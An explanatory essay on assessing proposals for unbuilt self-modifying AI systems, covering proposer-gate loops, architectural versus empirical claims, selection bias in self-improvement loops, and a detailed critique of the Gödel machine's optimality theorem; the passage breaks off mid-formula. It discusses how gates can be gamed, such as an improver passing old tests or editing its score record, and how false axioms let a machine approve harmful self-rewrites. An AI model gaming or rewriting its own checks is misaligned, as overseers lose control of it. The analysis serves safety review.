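# How to assess proposals for self-modifying AI systems that have not been built

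## What is being assessed when a self-modifying system exists only on paper?

A self-modifying AI system is a program that can change its own code, its parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) or its learning procedure while it runs. Engineers have built many such systems, but other designs exist only as papers, with no code or experiments. Reviewers still have to decide whether such a design would work and whether anyone should try it, but they have only a description of the system and the author's arguments about it.

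In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, note that Good supplied no mathematical or algorithmic framework. Researchers now call the process recursive self-improvement, though they disagree about what qualifies. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reserved the term for systems that get better at getting better. A computer virus that scrambles its own code to escape detection modifies itself without improving. An optimising program run on its own source code does improve, but in Yampolskiy's illustration it gains perhaps 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and soon nothing. He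 knew of no working recursive system in 2015. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) gives a looser definition, which plenty of existing software meets. It requires that the system take part in modifying itself, keep the modifications, and use the revised version for later work and later improvement.

### The loop of proposer, gate and successor

Most of these designs, built or not, use the same loop. One part of the system, the proposer, suggests a change, such as a code patch, a rewritten prompt or a newly trained version of the model. Another part, the gate, accepts or rejects it. The gate could be a test suite, an automated reviewer or a reward model (a model that scores another model's outputs). If the gate accepts the change, the system applies it, and the resulting system, called the successor, goes through the same loop. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov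 and colleagues, 2026) writes the current program as $p$, the candidate replacement as $q$ and the gate as a function $V$, with $V(p,q)=1$ for "accept" and $V(p,q)=0$ for "reject".

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) contains a small working example. A small model proposed a new strategy for itself, and the gate measured the model's accuracy on held-out material. The gate accepted the change because accuracy rose from 20% to 70%, and it rejected another candidate that lowered accuracy. The improver could not edit the gate's acceptance criteria. Passing an old test suite was not enough for a change to be adopted, since an improver can learn to pass old tests. The paper also reports a check of the gate's rules against all 72 possible combinations of inputs.

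Anyone with the code could repeat that run, but a reviewer of an unbuilt design has nothing to run and must work out from the text which changes the proposer would generate and which of them the gate would accept. This is harder when the system can rewrite its own gate, as some of the best-known unbuilt designs allow.

Surveys from 2026 give a fair idea of which self-modifying systems have been built. Ren and colleagues sort them into two families: those that retrain the parameters of a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) using data or feedback from their own activity, and those that edit only the scaffold around the model (its prompts, memory, tools and control logic). Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reviewed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all of them study improvement against a fixed outside standard, with people auditing the results. Of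 the 45 systems in *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), 69% improve against a target that a machine can check, such as an answer key, and the procedure that does the improving is almost always a fixed program. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes one exception, Hyperagents, which evolves an agent for tasks together with a second, editable agent that improves the first. Another, the Darwin Gödel Machine, rewrites its own code and checks the changes with tests instead of the proofs its namesake relies on. For physical systems such as robots, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) found no controlled comparison that isolates the benefit of letting a system edit its own improver. The more ambitious designs remain on paper: a machine that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite helps, or one that keeps its original goals through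 radical gains in intelligence. Chen and colleagues warn that they can see inside the leading AI companies only through what those companies publish, so more may have been built than the literature shows.

### Three kinds of document

Papers about unbuilt systems vary widely in how much they give a reviewer to work with, and those that give the most contain a formal specification with theorems. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) specifies a program that rewrites itself only after it has proved the rewrite useful. The paper defines the machine's internal state, clock, inputs and outputs, starting assumptions, and the six special instructions its proof search may use. It then states a theorem about every machine that meets the specification, including the conditions under which the theorem holds. A reviewer can check the proof line by line and separately ask whether a physical machine would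 meet those conditions.

An architecture with an informal argument is a looser kind of proposal. *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) presents a structure to wrap around another general AI system, with "an informal but careful argument" that the combination may keep its initial goals while it becomes radically more intelligent. The design has named parts with specific functions, and the claim about it is definite enough that a reviewer can look for a false premise or a step that doesn't follow. But no fixed rule settles whether an informal step is good enough, so two competent readers can disagree about the same step.

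Other proposals are sketches of intentions. In *Coding a Transhuman AI*, Yudkowsky (1998) announced a text with the alternative title "Notes on the Design of Self-Enhancing Intelligences". At 210 kilobytes, it was as long as a short book but, by his account, about half complete. Its subject was the "seed AI", which Yudkowsky defined in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, a notice for a later version, as an AI that can understand and rewrite its own source code. Half-finished design notes can show what their author wants to build and which parts he expects to need. Until the rest exists, a reviewer can probably help most by listing the missing definitions.

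A single paper can contain both proof and speculation. Alongside his theorem, Schmidhuber speculated that a machine with a hundred-year life might spend ten of those years building itself faster hardware, and that the design offers a technical justification of consciousness. The theorem establishes neither claim. Classifying a paper's claims one at a time is therefore safer than grading the paper as a whole.

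### Terms from logic and computing

The formal papers rely on a small vocabulary. A utility function gives each situation a number, higher for better, and so fixes what counts as an improvement. Schmidhuber's typical example is

$$u(s, Env) = E_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

where $s$ is the state of the machine, $Env$ the state of its surroundings, $r(\tau)$ the reward at step $\tau$, and $T$ the last step of the machine's life. The symbol $E_{\mu}$ stands for an average over the ways the surroundings might respond, weighted by their probability $\mu$. In words, the utility is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end. In one of his applications the machine receives a map of points with links of various lengths and has to find a closed route through all of them. Its only reward comes at time $T$ and equals 1 divided by the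 length of the best route so far, or 0 if it has found none. Shorter routes score higher and nothing else counts.

A formal theory consists of a symbolic language, a list of starting statements called axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. A theorem is any statement that can be proved this way. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, the total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain two-bit input is 11. Combined with the statement that the input is 11 at step 40, this axiom yields the theorem that the reward rises by 3 at step 40. A simple program can check a proof, because it only has to compare each line with the axioms, the rules and the earlier lines. Finding a proof is much harder, and often nobody can tell in advance how long the search will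 take.

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if it proves only true statements. Every sound theory is consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory can be unsound. Suppose the hardware in the example actually gives a reward of 2, but the axiom puts it at 3. If the other axioms don't contradict the wrong figure, the theory is still consistent but proves false statements about the reward. A gate that relied on this theory could accept a harmful change on the basis of a valid proof. A theory can also fail to prove true statements. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that this is the case for every consistent formal theory that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and has axioms that a program can list.

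(The word "sound" has a second use in this literature. Moser and colleagues apply it to gates: a sound gate never accepts a change that is not an improvement. They also call this property reliability, which avoids the clash.)

A computable procedure is one that a program can carry out by following fixed rules. Some programs produce an answer and stop, others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which a given program will do. For example, a program could test the even numbers above 2 in order and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It will run forever if Goldbach's conjecture is true, but the conjecture has been unsolved since 1742, and running the program for any length of time could not show that it never stops.

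The halting problem is to find one procedure that takes any program, with any input, and correctly reports whether the program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computable procedure can do this. If one could, somebody could write a program that applies the procedure to the program's own code and does the opposite of the verdict, looping forever if the verdict is "stops" and stopping if the verdict is "runs forever". Either way, the verdict would be wrong. Many individual programs are still easy to judge, and running a program for a million steps shows whether it stops within that many.

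This matters for self-modification because a gate must always stop and return a decision. Moser and colleagues point out that a successor's true score, meaning how good it really is, can depend on behaviour with no time limit, and they allow for true scores that no program can compute. Real gates instead use a proxy score, a measurement that the gate can finish, such as the number of tests a candidate passes in an hour.

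### Why the judgment may have to come first

Building a small version and watching it is usually a better test than reading the proposal, but some designs rule this out because they need computing power that nobody has. Yampolskiy describes a brute-force route to self-improvement in which the system considers every possible string of source code up to some length and picks one that it can prove to be an improvement. In theory the search finds a superior program if one exists, but there are about $10^{301}$ strings of just 1,000 bits, the equivalent of about 125 characters of text. Marcus Hutter's AIXI(t,l), a related design that does not modify itself, has the same problem. As Schmidhuber describes it, the system must examine all proofs up to some length $L$ before its first action, which takes time on the order of $L \cdot 2^L$. Each extra bit of permitted proof length slightly more than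 doubles that time.

Other designs require a component that does not exist. Goertzel's structure is meant to be built around a working general AI system, and it also uses a powerful specialised program to estimate probabilities. Nobody had a general AI system in 2014, so the argument for the design had to assume that its most difficult part was available.

The third obstacle is that a trial could be dangerous. A system that rewrites itself might do harm before anyone understood what it had become, so testing it could cause the harm that the reviewer wants to assess beforehand. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, reports that AI companies are starting to pursue recursive self-improvement while many of the people involved ask whether humanity should start it at all, and on what conditions. He argues that there are not yet clear frameworks for thinking about the likely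 outcomes. He also treats the decision to start as a game, because each party has to choose while another faces the same choice.

Some of these obstacles are easier to overcome with time than others. Faster computers barely help with a search that doubles in size with every added bit, but a missing component can become available later. Ren and colleagues observe that earlier self-improving systems had to search through low-level code or raw network weights, and that foundation models have made this easier by letting a system work on itself in natural language. The danger grows as such components become available. Conitzer attributes the present concern to current AI's skill in programming, mathematics and research, which has made an old and abstract idea look plausible.

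## How do architectural claims differ from empirical claims?

Suppose a proposal for an unbuilt system states that the system will never adopt a change before running its tests, and that it will become a better programmer over time. The first claim is architectural, so a reviewer can check it by reading the description and confirming that every route to adopting a change passes through the tests. The second claim is empirical. Reading the description can't settle it, because it depends on how good the system's suggested changes turn out to be.

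The promise about tests is an architectural claim because it holds for every machine that meets the design's specification. The promise about programming is an empirical claim because its truth depends on facts about the components, data, environment or costs that somebody has to measure. Authors often combine the two kinds in a conditional claim of the form "if component C meets condition X, the system has property Y". A proof can establish this conditional even when nobody knows whether any real component meets X.

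### Two tests for a claim

One way to distinguish architectural from empirical claims is to imagine replacing a component with any other that meets the same specification, and ask whether the claim still holds. Suppose the specification requires only that the proposer output a program as text. A leading language model meets this requirement, but so does a generator of random characters. With random characters, the system still runs its tests before every change, but it almost certainly won't become a better programmer. If the author objects that nobody would install such a proposer, the specification should state what the proposer must be able to do, and somebody will have to find out whether the actual proposer can do it.

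The other test is to ask what observation would refute the claim. Worse results on new tasks after fifty accepted changes would count against "the system becomes a better programmer". An untested change in the logs of a running system would show that the builders had departed from the specification, which is different from refuting the claim that the design tests every change. A claim is too vague to assess if nobody can describe either a proof of it or an observation that would refute it, as with "the system will transcend its initial design".

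Some empirical claims need much more observation than others. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a single controlled run in which a self-modifying system made one change to itself under fixed rules. The paper concludes that such a system can be built and that a modification can alter measurable results, but it states that the run does not demonstrate convergence, long-term stability or safety guarantees. One run is enough to show that such a system can be built, but a claim of stability needs many runs with many modifications each.

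### An agent that keeps its best score

A hypothetical design shows how similar the two kinds of claim can be. An agent has 100 fixed tasks and a record that holds one program and its score, the number of tasks it solved. In each round, a proposer writes a new program and a gate runs it on the 100 tasks. If the new program solves more tasks than the recorded one did, the gate replaces the recorded program and score with the new ones, and otherwise it leaves the record unchanged.

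The claim that the recorded score never falls is architectural because it can be proved from two facts in the specification alone, that only the gate writes to the record and that it writes only higher scores. The claim holds whether the proposer is brilliant, random or hostile. It is also rather weak, since an agent that rejected every proposal would satisfy it too.

"The agent gets better" sounds like the same claim in plainer words, but it is empirical. It concerns the true score, which here means the share of all tasks of this sort that the program would solve, including tasks outside the 100. Suppose the proposer writes 20 programs that are all equally good, each with a true score of 70%. A program's score on the 100 tasks will usually miss 70% by a few points, because 100 tasks are a small sample. The standard deviation, the usual measure of such scatter, is

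$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.046,$$

or 4.6 percentage points. If the 20 scores are independent, the highest of them lies on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The agent should therefore end up with a recorded score of about $70 + 1.87 \times 4.6 \approx 78.6\%$. (This treats the scores as following a bell curve. The exact figure for whole numbers of tasks is about 78.3%.) The record shows a gain of more than 8 points over a typical proposal, and the agent is no better than when it started.

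*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves that the best of several independent noisy scores always overstates the average in this way. The chance that one score is at most $x$ is $F(x)$, so the chance that all $N$ scores are at most $x$ is $F(x)^N$, which is smaller than $F(x)$ whenever $F(x)$ is strictly between 0 and 1. In the example, a single program solves more than 75 tasks about 11% of the time, but the best of 20 does so about 91% of the time.

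The size of the overstatement depends on the proposer. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the expected overstatement for the best of $K$ candidates on a fresh set of tasks as

$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the candidates' measured results, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from real differences in quality, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution (1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16). The 20 equal programs have no real differences, so $h^2 = 0$ and the whole gain is luck. Suppose instead that their true scores also vary, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. Then $h^2$ is one half, and the winner should record about 82% and have a true score of about 76%. In this case the agent has improved, although its architecture is the same. A reviewer can't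 determine $h^2$ from the design, because it depends on what the proposer writes.

Hu and Tang also measured the effect in real loops, where small Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school math problems. In each round the model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current one. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of new versions were real improvements, depending on the setting. When the loop reused the same 16 test items in every round, the final recorded score exceeded accuracy on 600 separate items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

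More tasks therefore make the record more accurate. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of the same bias in public rankings of language models, reports that halving the number of tasks multiplies the bias by about $\sqrt{2}$, which would raise the invented agent's 8.6 points to about 12. But a more accurate record doesn't mean the agent is improving. In Hu and Tang's loops, larger test sets led to larger real gains in question classification but not in mathematics.

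### Conditional claims and bridging assumptions

An author can make "the agent gets better" an architectural claim by adding the condition that the gate accepts only improvements. The claim is then beyond dispute, but only because the condition assumes everything that was in doubt. In a less trivial example, Moser and colleagues prove that a gate can be both reliable and thorough if it has a finite list of proposals and a limit on evaluation time. Their guarantee covers only the score that the gate can compute within that limit. Whether that score tracks true quality remains an empirical question.

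According to *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025), a system that edits its own architecture can still learn reliably from examples, whatever their source, if and only if the whole collection of predictors reachable through its edits has bounded capacity. (Capacity here is the largest number of examples that the collection can label in every possible way.) The paper notes that limits on the individual versions do not imply a limit on all of them together, so checking that each version has finite capacity is not enough. For example, an agent that may add one more adjustable term at every step, forever, has finite capacity at each step but no overall limit.

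Applying a theorem to an actual machine requires a bridging assumption that the machine satisfies the theorem's hypotheses. For an unbuilt machine, this assumption is usually the weakest part of the case. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) states one openly. The theory concerns agents that rewrite only the scaffold around a fixed language model, and its basic setting assumes that the tasks users bring do not depend on which version of the agent they are using. That could easily fail, since users will probably start giving an agent large repairs once they find it has become good at small ones. The theorem would still be valid, but it would no longer describe the agent. The paper includes a separate analysis for tasks that do depend on the agent.

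### Eight typical claims

The table applies the two tests to the kinds of claims authors make about self-modifying systems. Each architectural verdict assumes that the specification includes the mechanism in the last column.

| Claim | Kind | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator can restore any earlier version of the system. | Architectural | The system saves a complete copy before each change. |
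| The operator can undo any harm that a change causes. | Empirical | Some harm happens outside the system. |
| No change takes effect until a person approves it. | Architectural | The only route to a change runs through an approval step. |
| People stay in control of what the system becomes. | Empirical | Reviewers may approve changes that they do not understand. |
| Because the system can rewrite all its code, it can get better at any task. | Empirical | The proposer has to find better code, and the gate has to recognise it. |
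| The gate decides within an hour. | Architectural | A timer stops the evaluation and rejects the change. |
| Each improvement makes the next one come sooner. | Empirical | Later improvements may be harder to find. |
| The system's goals never change, because its goal file is read-only. | Empirical | The behaviour that the file produces depends on the model that reads it. |

Several of the empirical claims look architectural because they appear next to a claim that is architectural. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) distinguishes the two carefully. It describes an architecture that records an agent's rules and behaviours in a log, including any changes to the rules. An operator can replay a run as it was before a change and see where behaviour diverged, but replaying the log doesn't undo external actions, such as sending an email. The paper claims that this architecture removes specific obstacles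 to self-improvement, and states that it neither presents nor measures a self-improving agent.

The goal file is the most misleading case in the table. A reviewer can verify from the design that its text can't change. But suppose the file contains the instruction "protect the user's interests" and the system replaces its language model with a retrained one. The new model may interpret the same words as permitting something the old one refused. To find out, someone would have to test both models on the same difficult cases and compare their behavior.

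Authors can spare reviewers some of this work by labelling their claims. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) lists nine of its claims as hypotheses to test. One is that outside checks and protected benchmarks will let through fewer bad versions than the system's own judgment. Another is that a system that also improves its improvement procedure will progress more efficiently than one with the same computing power and a fixed procedure. None of the nine concerns whether the agent keeps its goals.

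### What does a cognitive architecture assert?

Researchers who build models of the human mind have argued about a similar distinction for decades. A cognitive architecture is the fixed machinery, such as memories and a cycle for choosing actions, that a program uses to apply its knowledge. Supporters of an architecture present it as both software and a theory of the mind, so critics have asked which features of the software are part of the theory.

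Newell and Simon (1975), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, described every new program as an experiment. They thought a few runs could be enough, because researchers can open a program up and relate its behaviour to its structure. Their main example was the hypothesis that a physical symbol system (roughly, a machine that stores and manipulates symbols standing for things and processes) has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligence. They called this both an "architectural assertion" and an empirical hypothesis that could be false. Although it is a claim about structure, it is empirical by the tests above, because no specification implies it and finding a generally intelligent system that was not a symbol system would refute it.

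Newell later proposed Soar, a cognitive architecture, as a candidate for a unified theory of the mind. In *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995), Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice concluded that Soar was "ill specified" as a theory. Part of the trouble is that a program can't run until its programmer has fixed every detail, including many that the theory leaves open. In *A systematic methodology for cognitive modelling* (1996), Cooper, Fox and colleagues tried to separate Soar's theory from its implementation by rewriting it in a language designed to keep the two apart. They then applied the replacement test to a real program by changing how Soar's working memory functioned and observing the results.

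Cooper and Shallice had also predicted from Soar's description that a person doing two tasks at once would inevitably be slower on the main one, by up to 120 milliseconds, because Soar, in Newell's style of modelling, selects one mental operation at a time. The human data they cited did not show this delay. Lallement and John (1998), in *Cognitive Architecture and Modeling Idiom*, checked the argument by building the model. Their simulated person kept a cursor on a target with one hand and responded to arrows with the other. The one-at-a-time model matched human performance about as well as two models that allowed more to happen in parallel, and all three had average errors below 10%. The predicted delay did not appear, because Soar can select an action, wait, and switch to a different one before carrying it out. The delay had looked like a consequence of the architecture, but it depended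 on a detail of how the model used the architecture.

The same experiment is also a problem for Soar's supporters. Lallement and John had in effect swapped one cognitive processor for another, and the results hardly changed. Thinking accounted for only 20% to 30% of the time on the path that determined how fast the models responded to the arrows. The eye and hand components, which all three models shared, mattered more. A good match with human data was therefore weak evidence for any one of the three.

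Architectures are also difficult to refute because their supporters can adjust the assumptions around them. *Beyond Single-Level Accounts* (Cooper and Peebles, 2015) describes earlier simulations of a medical diagnosis task in which three quite different classes of model all reproduced the main human results once each had suitable extra assumptions. *The role of falsification in the development of cognitive architectures* (Cooper, 2007) argues that this need not be fatal if researchers follow the philosopher Imre Lakatos and judge the whole series of revisions instead of looking for one decisive failure. But Cooper's earlier study of Soar and a rival called ACT-R, *Cognitive architectures as Lakatosian research programmes* (2006), found that the histories of both contained steps that were pseudo-scientific by Lakatos's standards. Someone proposing an unbuilt self-modifying system can revise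 it even more freely, because there is no running program to contradict the new version. It seems reasonable to ask that each revision add a prediction that could fail.

### Specifications are never complete

This history supports an objection to the distinction between architectural and empirical claims. An architectural claim is meant to hold for every machine that meets the specification, but no specification covers everything, and the omitted details can determine what a machine does. Lallement and John found that one rule in one of their three models, which saved a step when the same arrow appeared twice in a row, lowered the average response time by about 25 milliseconds. Published descriptions often omit such details, and they concluded that fully understanding a model requires its code. An unbuilt system has no code, so on this view every claim about how it would behave is partly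 a guess about details that nobody has written down, and people call a claim "architectural" only because the guess feels safe.

An incomplete specification can still support a proof, because a reader can see which details the proof uses. The description of the 100-task agent leaves out the programming language, the order of the tasks and nearly everything about the proposer. The proof that the recorded score never falls uses none of these, so it holds however the builder fills them in. It does require that only the gate can write to the record. If the description leaves open whether a program under test could edit the record file, a careful reader of the proof will notice the missing premise. The author can then add it to the specification, and somebody has to check the bridging assumption that the finished machine protects the file. Gaps in the specification add conditions to the proof,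 but they don't change which claims follow from those conditions and which need measurement.

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, and most informal arguments since, have no explicit premises, so nobody can be sure which omitted details they rely on. Cooper and Shallice's mistaken prediction shows that even expert readers can get this wrong. The objection is therefore largely right for such designs. A reviewer can still label a claim architectural, but should treat the label as provisional until someone has written out the premises.

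## What does a proof about a self-improving design establish?

Most arguments about self-improving machines leave some of their premises unstated. The best-known exception is Schmidhuber's argument for the Gödel machine, which he specified in 2003 in a paper that reached its fifth version in 2006. The paper lists the assumptions behind its main theorem, so a reader can work out how much the proof establishes. It proves less than "globally optimal" suggests. The theorem covers only the changes that the machine makes, and it gives no reason to expect any. It also needs a stronger assumption about the axioms than the one in the paper.

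### The machine and its axioms

The machine runs once, for $T$ steps. Its whole memory is one string of bits, $s$, and at every step the hardware computes the next string from the current one and the state of the surroundings. Within the string, $time$ is a clock, $x$ holds inputs, $y$ holds outputs and $p$ holds the software. At step 1 the software has two parts, which run side by side. A problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning program, interacts with the surroundings. A proof searcher looks for a provably good way to rewrite $p$.

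The searcher reasons from a list of axioms, which is itself part of $p$. There are six groups of them:

- Hardware axioms describe how memory changes from one step to the next. In one example, the register that holds the address of the next instruction goes up by 1 at each step, unless a certain bit signals a jump.
- Reward axioms fix the cost of each instruction and the value of certain inputs, such as the signal a robot receives when it bumps into an obstacle.
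- Environment axioms limit how the surroundings can respond. They can be very loose (the responses follow some computable probability distribution) or so tight that everything is predictable.
- Uncertainty axioms are the standard ones for arithmetic and probability. They allow a proof to conclude, for example, that at some point in the next 15,597 steps a certain input will arrive with probability above 0.998.
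- Initial-state axioms record what was in memory at step 1, including the software.
- Utility axioms define the utility function $u$.

Schmidhuber argues that $p$ can contain a complete description of itself without any fundamental problem of circularity, because a program can include a routine that prints its own text.

The searcher tries out short programs called proof techniques, which build proofs using six special instructions. The first adds an axiom to the proof, and the second derives a new line from two earlier ones. A third deletes lines to free memory. A fourth stores a candidate rewriting program in a variable called *switchprog*, and a fifth, *check*, tests whether the proof has reached its goal. The sixth, *state2theorem*, reads part of the machine's memory and adds what it finds to the proof as a theorem, for example that bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at step 7,775,555. The theorem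 needs no derivation because it records what was just read from memory. This lets proofs use inputs from the machine's surroundings and the output of a program that would take longer to analyse than to run.

### The target theorem

The search ends when the last line of a proof is a target theorem, which has the form

$$u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 1),\, Env(t_1)\big] \;>\; u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 0),\, Env(t_1)\big].$$

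*switchbit* is a single bit of memory that starts at 0, and $t_1$ is a time in the near future. The symbol $\oplus$ means "the same state, except that this bit has this value". The machine will run *switchprog* if the bit is 1 and continue with its current software if it is 0. The formula therefore means that the machine's expected reward is higher if it runs the rewriting program at $t_1$ than if it doesn't.

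When *check* finds a target theorem, it makes sure there is still time to act before $t_1$. It then sets *switchbit* to 1, waits until $t_1$ has passed, and hands control to *switchprog*. The specification allows no other way to change the bit or start the program. Once running, *switchprog* may rewrite everything in memory, including the proof searcher, except parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock and the inputs.

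The right-hand side of the formula includes the value of better rewrites the machine might find later, because the current software includes the searcher, which would keep running. Suppose a rewrite available now would raise the machine's total reward from 100 to 110, but the searcher would soon find another that raises it to nearly 150. The value of waiting is then nearly 150, so the inequality is false and the machine should reject the first rewrite. In Serious Science's *Gödel Machine*, a lecture for a general audience, Schmidhuber describes the condition more loosely, as a theorem that the rewrite brings more reward per time than before. A machine that used this looser condition would accept the first rewrite and get 110.

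### The Global Optimality Theorem

The main result, Theorem 4.1, applies when the utility function can be expressed in the formal language and the underlying formal system is consistent. Under these conditions, any change the machine makes by proving a target theorem is "globally optimal", meaning that starting the current *switchprog* has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

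At $t_1$ the machine can either switch or keep searching. The second option covers every program the searcher might produce later, possibly infinitely many. Schmidhuber argues that, assuming consistency, the searcher could have proved that switching brings more reward only if the current *switchprog* were the best choice. Since the searcher did prove it, switching is the best choice.

Most of the content of Theorem 4.1 comes from the definition of the target theorem. The conclusion of Theorem 4.1 is close to the target inequality put into words, and the proof adds only the step from "the searcher has proved this inequality" to "this inequality is true". An audit has to examine that step and what the inequality compares.

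Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed version, with $\geq$ in place of $>$. The machine then changes itself as soon as it can prove that a change won't make things worse, so the theorem guarantees less. This version probably allows more changes, but some of them may bring no benefit.

### Optimal compared with what?

A "globally optimal" rewrite is optimal relative to what the machine's initial searcher would otherwise have found, so it may not produce the best possible program. Suppose some rewrite would multiply the machine's reward by 100, but the searcher would need longer than the machine's lifetime to find it. A rewrite that doubles the reward can then count as globally optimal, because the machine would gain nothing by waiting. A worse searcher can therefore make the condition easier to meet. Schmidhuber acknowledges this dependence on the searcher when he writes that the theorem expresses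 optimality with respect to the chosen initial proof searcher.

The result is also relative to the utility function, which can be any function the formal language can express, including a foolish one. If a task rewards nothing except repeating one action as fast as possible, Schmidhuber notes, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. He calls such environments uninteresting, but a designer who specified the wrong reward by mistake could get the same outcome, and it would still be optimal under the theorem. The design is meant to prevent the machine from later replacing its utility function with a "bogus" one that promises huge rewards. The machine has to evaluate the swap with its present utility function, under which those promised rewards don't count.

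The axioms need the most care, because the machine uses them to judge every proposed change, including changes to the axioms. If the first set is wrong, the machine will use the wrong axioms to decide whether to correct them. Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, a journal version of the same work, allows the machine to change its axioms if the change is provably useful according to the old ones. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, point out that the text of the axioms sits in memory that the machine can rewrite. The text's only protection is the machine's evaluation of each proposed change.

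### A guarantee that an idle machine would satisfy

Theorem 4.1 is a vacuous guarantee, meaning that a system that never changes itself would also satisfy it. A Gödel machine whose axioms contain almost nothing about its surroundings can't prove anything useful about future rewards, so it never finds a target theorem and runs its original software until it stops. The guarantee that every change is globally optimal still holds, because the machine makes no changes. Moser and colleagues make the same point about gates in general, observing that a gate that rejects every update never accepts a bad one.

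Schmidhuber says that the axioms must be strong enough to permit proofs of target theorems, and he gives examples in which such proofs should be easy. In one, the machine starts with a problem solver that has a very long set-up phase, in a world where pressing a lever always brings reward. With suitable axioms, a short proof shows that the machine should abandon the set-up and start pressing the lever. In another, a small rewrite doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. The machine only needs to prove which option has the higher utility, without calculating either exactly, and installing the rewrite takes negligible time compared with a long life.

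These examples make it plausible that some Gödel machines would improve themselves, but they don't show that an interesting one would. In the lever example, the designer chose a simple world and supplied the axioms that make the gain obvious. The faster subroutine is a more realistic case, but Schmidhuber says only that such a proof "may be easy", and the proof would still have to cover whatever the searcher might find by waiting. He also writes that we usually don't know in advance whether a given problem solver can be changed in a provably good way, and he offers the machine as a way to find out.

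### A consistent theory can approve a harmful change

The proof of Theorem 4.1 assumes that the searcher can't prove a false target theorem. Consistency alone doesn't ensure this, since a consistent theory can still prove false statements.

Suppose a machine receives 1 unit of reward each time it finishes a certain routine. The routine takes 10 steps, and the machine will run for another 1,000,000 steps. Its processor has a block-copy instruction that the current software never uses. According to one of the hardware axioms, this instruction takes 1 step, but on the actual chip it takes 16. The searcher evaluates a *switchprog* that spends 1,000 steps installing a new routine made up of one block copy and 4 other steps. Ignore the time proof search takes, and suppose the axioms imply that waiting could only delay the gain.

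| Option | Steps per routine | Reward over the rest of the machine's life |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the current software | 10 | 100,000 |
| Switch, according to the axioms | 5 | 199,800 |
| Switch, on the actual chip | 20 | 49,950 |

The searcher can prove from the axioms that switching nearly doubles the reward. The proof is valid, so *check* sets the bit, and the machine loses half of its future reward. The axioms are still consistent, because they would all be true of a machine with a faster copy instruction. The example therefore satisfies both hypotheses of Theorem 4.1 but not its conclusion.

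The theorem therefore needs a sound theory. Consistency is enough in the special case where the comparison in the target theorem is a finite calculation and the theory proves the correct result of every such calculation. A consistent theory could not then also prove a wrong result, because the two proofs would contradict each other. But a theory only gets these calculations right if its axioms describe the machine correctly, and in the example they don't.

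A false hardware axiom can also make the theory inconsistent later. Suppose the new software keeps the proof searcher, and a proof technique uses *state2theorem* to read the clock before and after a block copy. The two readings are at least 16 steps apart, while the axioms imply a much smaller gap, so the theory contains a contradiction. In standard logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so the searcher could prove a target theorem for any *switchprog*, however harmful.

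Schmidhuber comes close to the problem of false axioms when he discusses unreliable hardware. He writes that all physical hardware makes errors, so the most realistic Gödel machine may be one whose theorems hold only with some probability. He adds that such a machine avoids certain problems with consistency, because an observation can differ from a prediction with probability below 1 without contradicting it. He is right, but the axioms can still be false. If an axiom gives a probability of 0.999 that the block copy takes 1 step, no single slow copy contradicts it. The theory stays consistent, and the machine can go on proving that harmful changes are useful.

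On a charitable reading, Theorem 4.1 is about an abstract machine. Schmidhuber writes that any abstract hardware model can be fully axiomatized, and that his six instructions make it impossible to insert an incorrect theorem into a proof. Both remarks make sense if the abstract machine is defined as whatever the axioms describe, which makes the axioms true by construction. "Consistency" can then be read as "soundness", and the theorem is correct. Moser and colleagues seem to read the design this way, since they describe it as a gate with a "fixed sound proof system". To apply the theorem to a physical machine, someone still has to assume that the axioms are true of the actual chip and its surroundings.

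Schmidhuber's 2009 version still assumes only consistency. Zhang and colleagues prove that a class of their own self-modifying programs makes the same rewrites as Gödel machines and so inherits the optimality guarantee. One step in their proof is that consistency "turns the proof into a true utility comparison", but the block-copy machine is a counterexample to that step.

### The constant hidden in the search time

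The paper's other main result, Theorem 5.1, concerns how long the initial searcher takes. The searcher assigns each proof technique $w$ a probability, for example

$$P(w) = K^{-l(w)},$$

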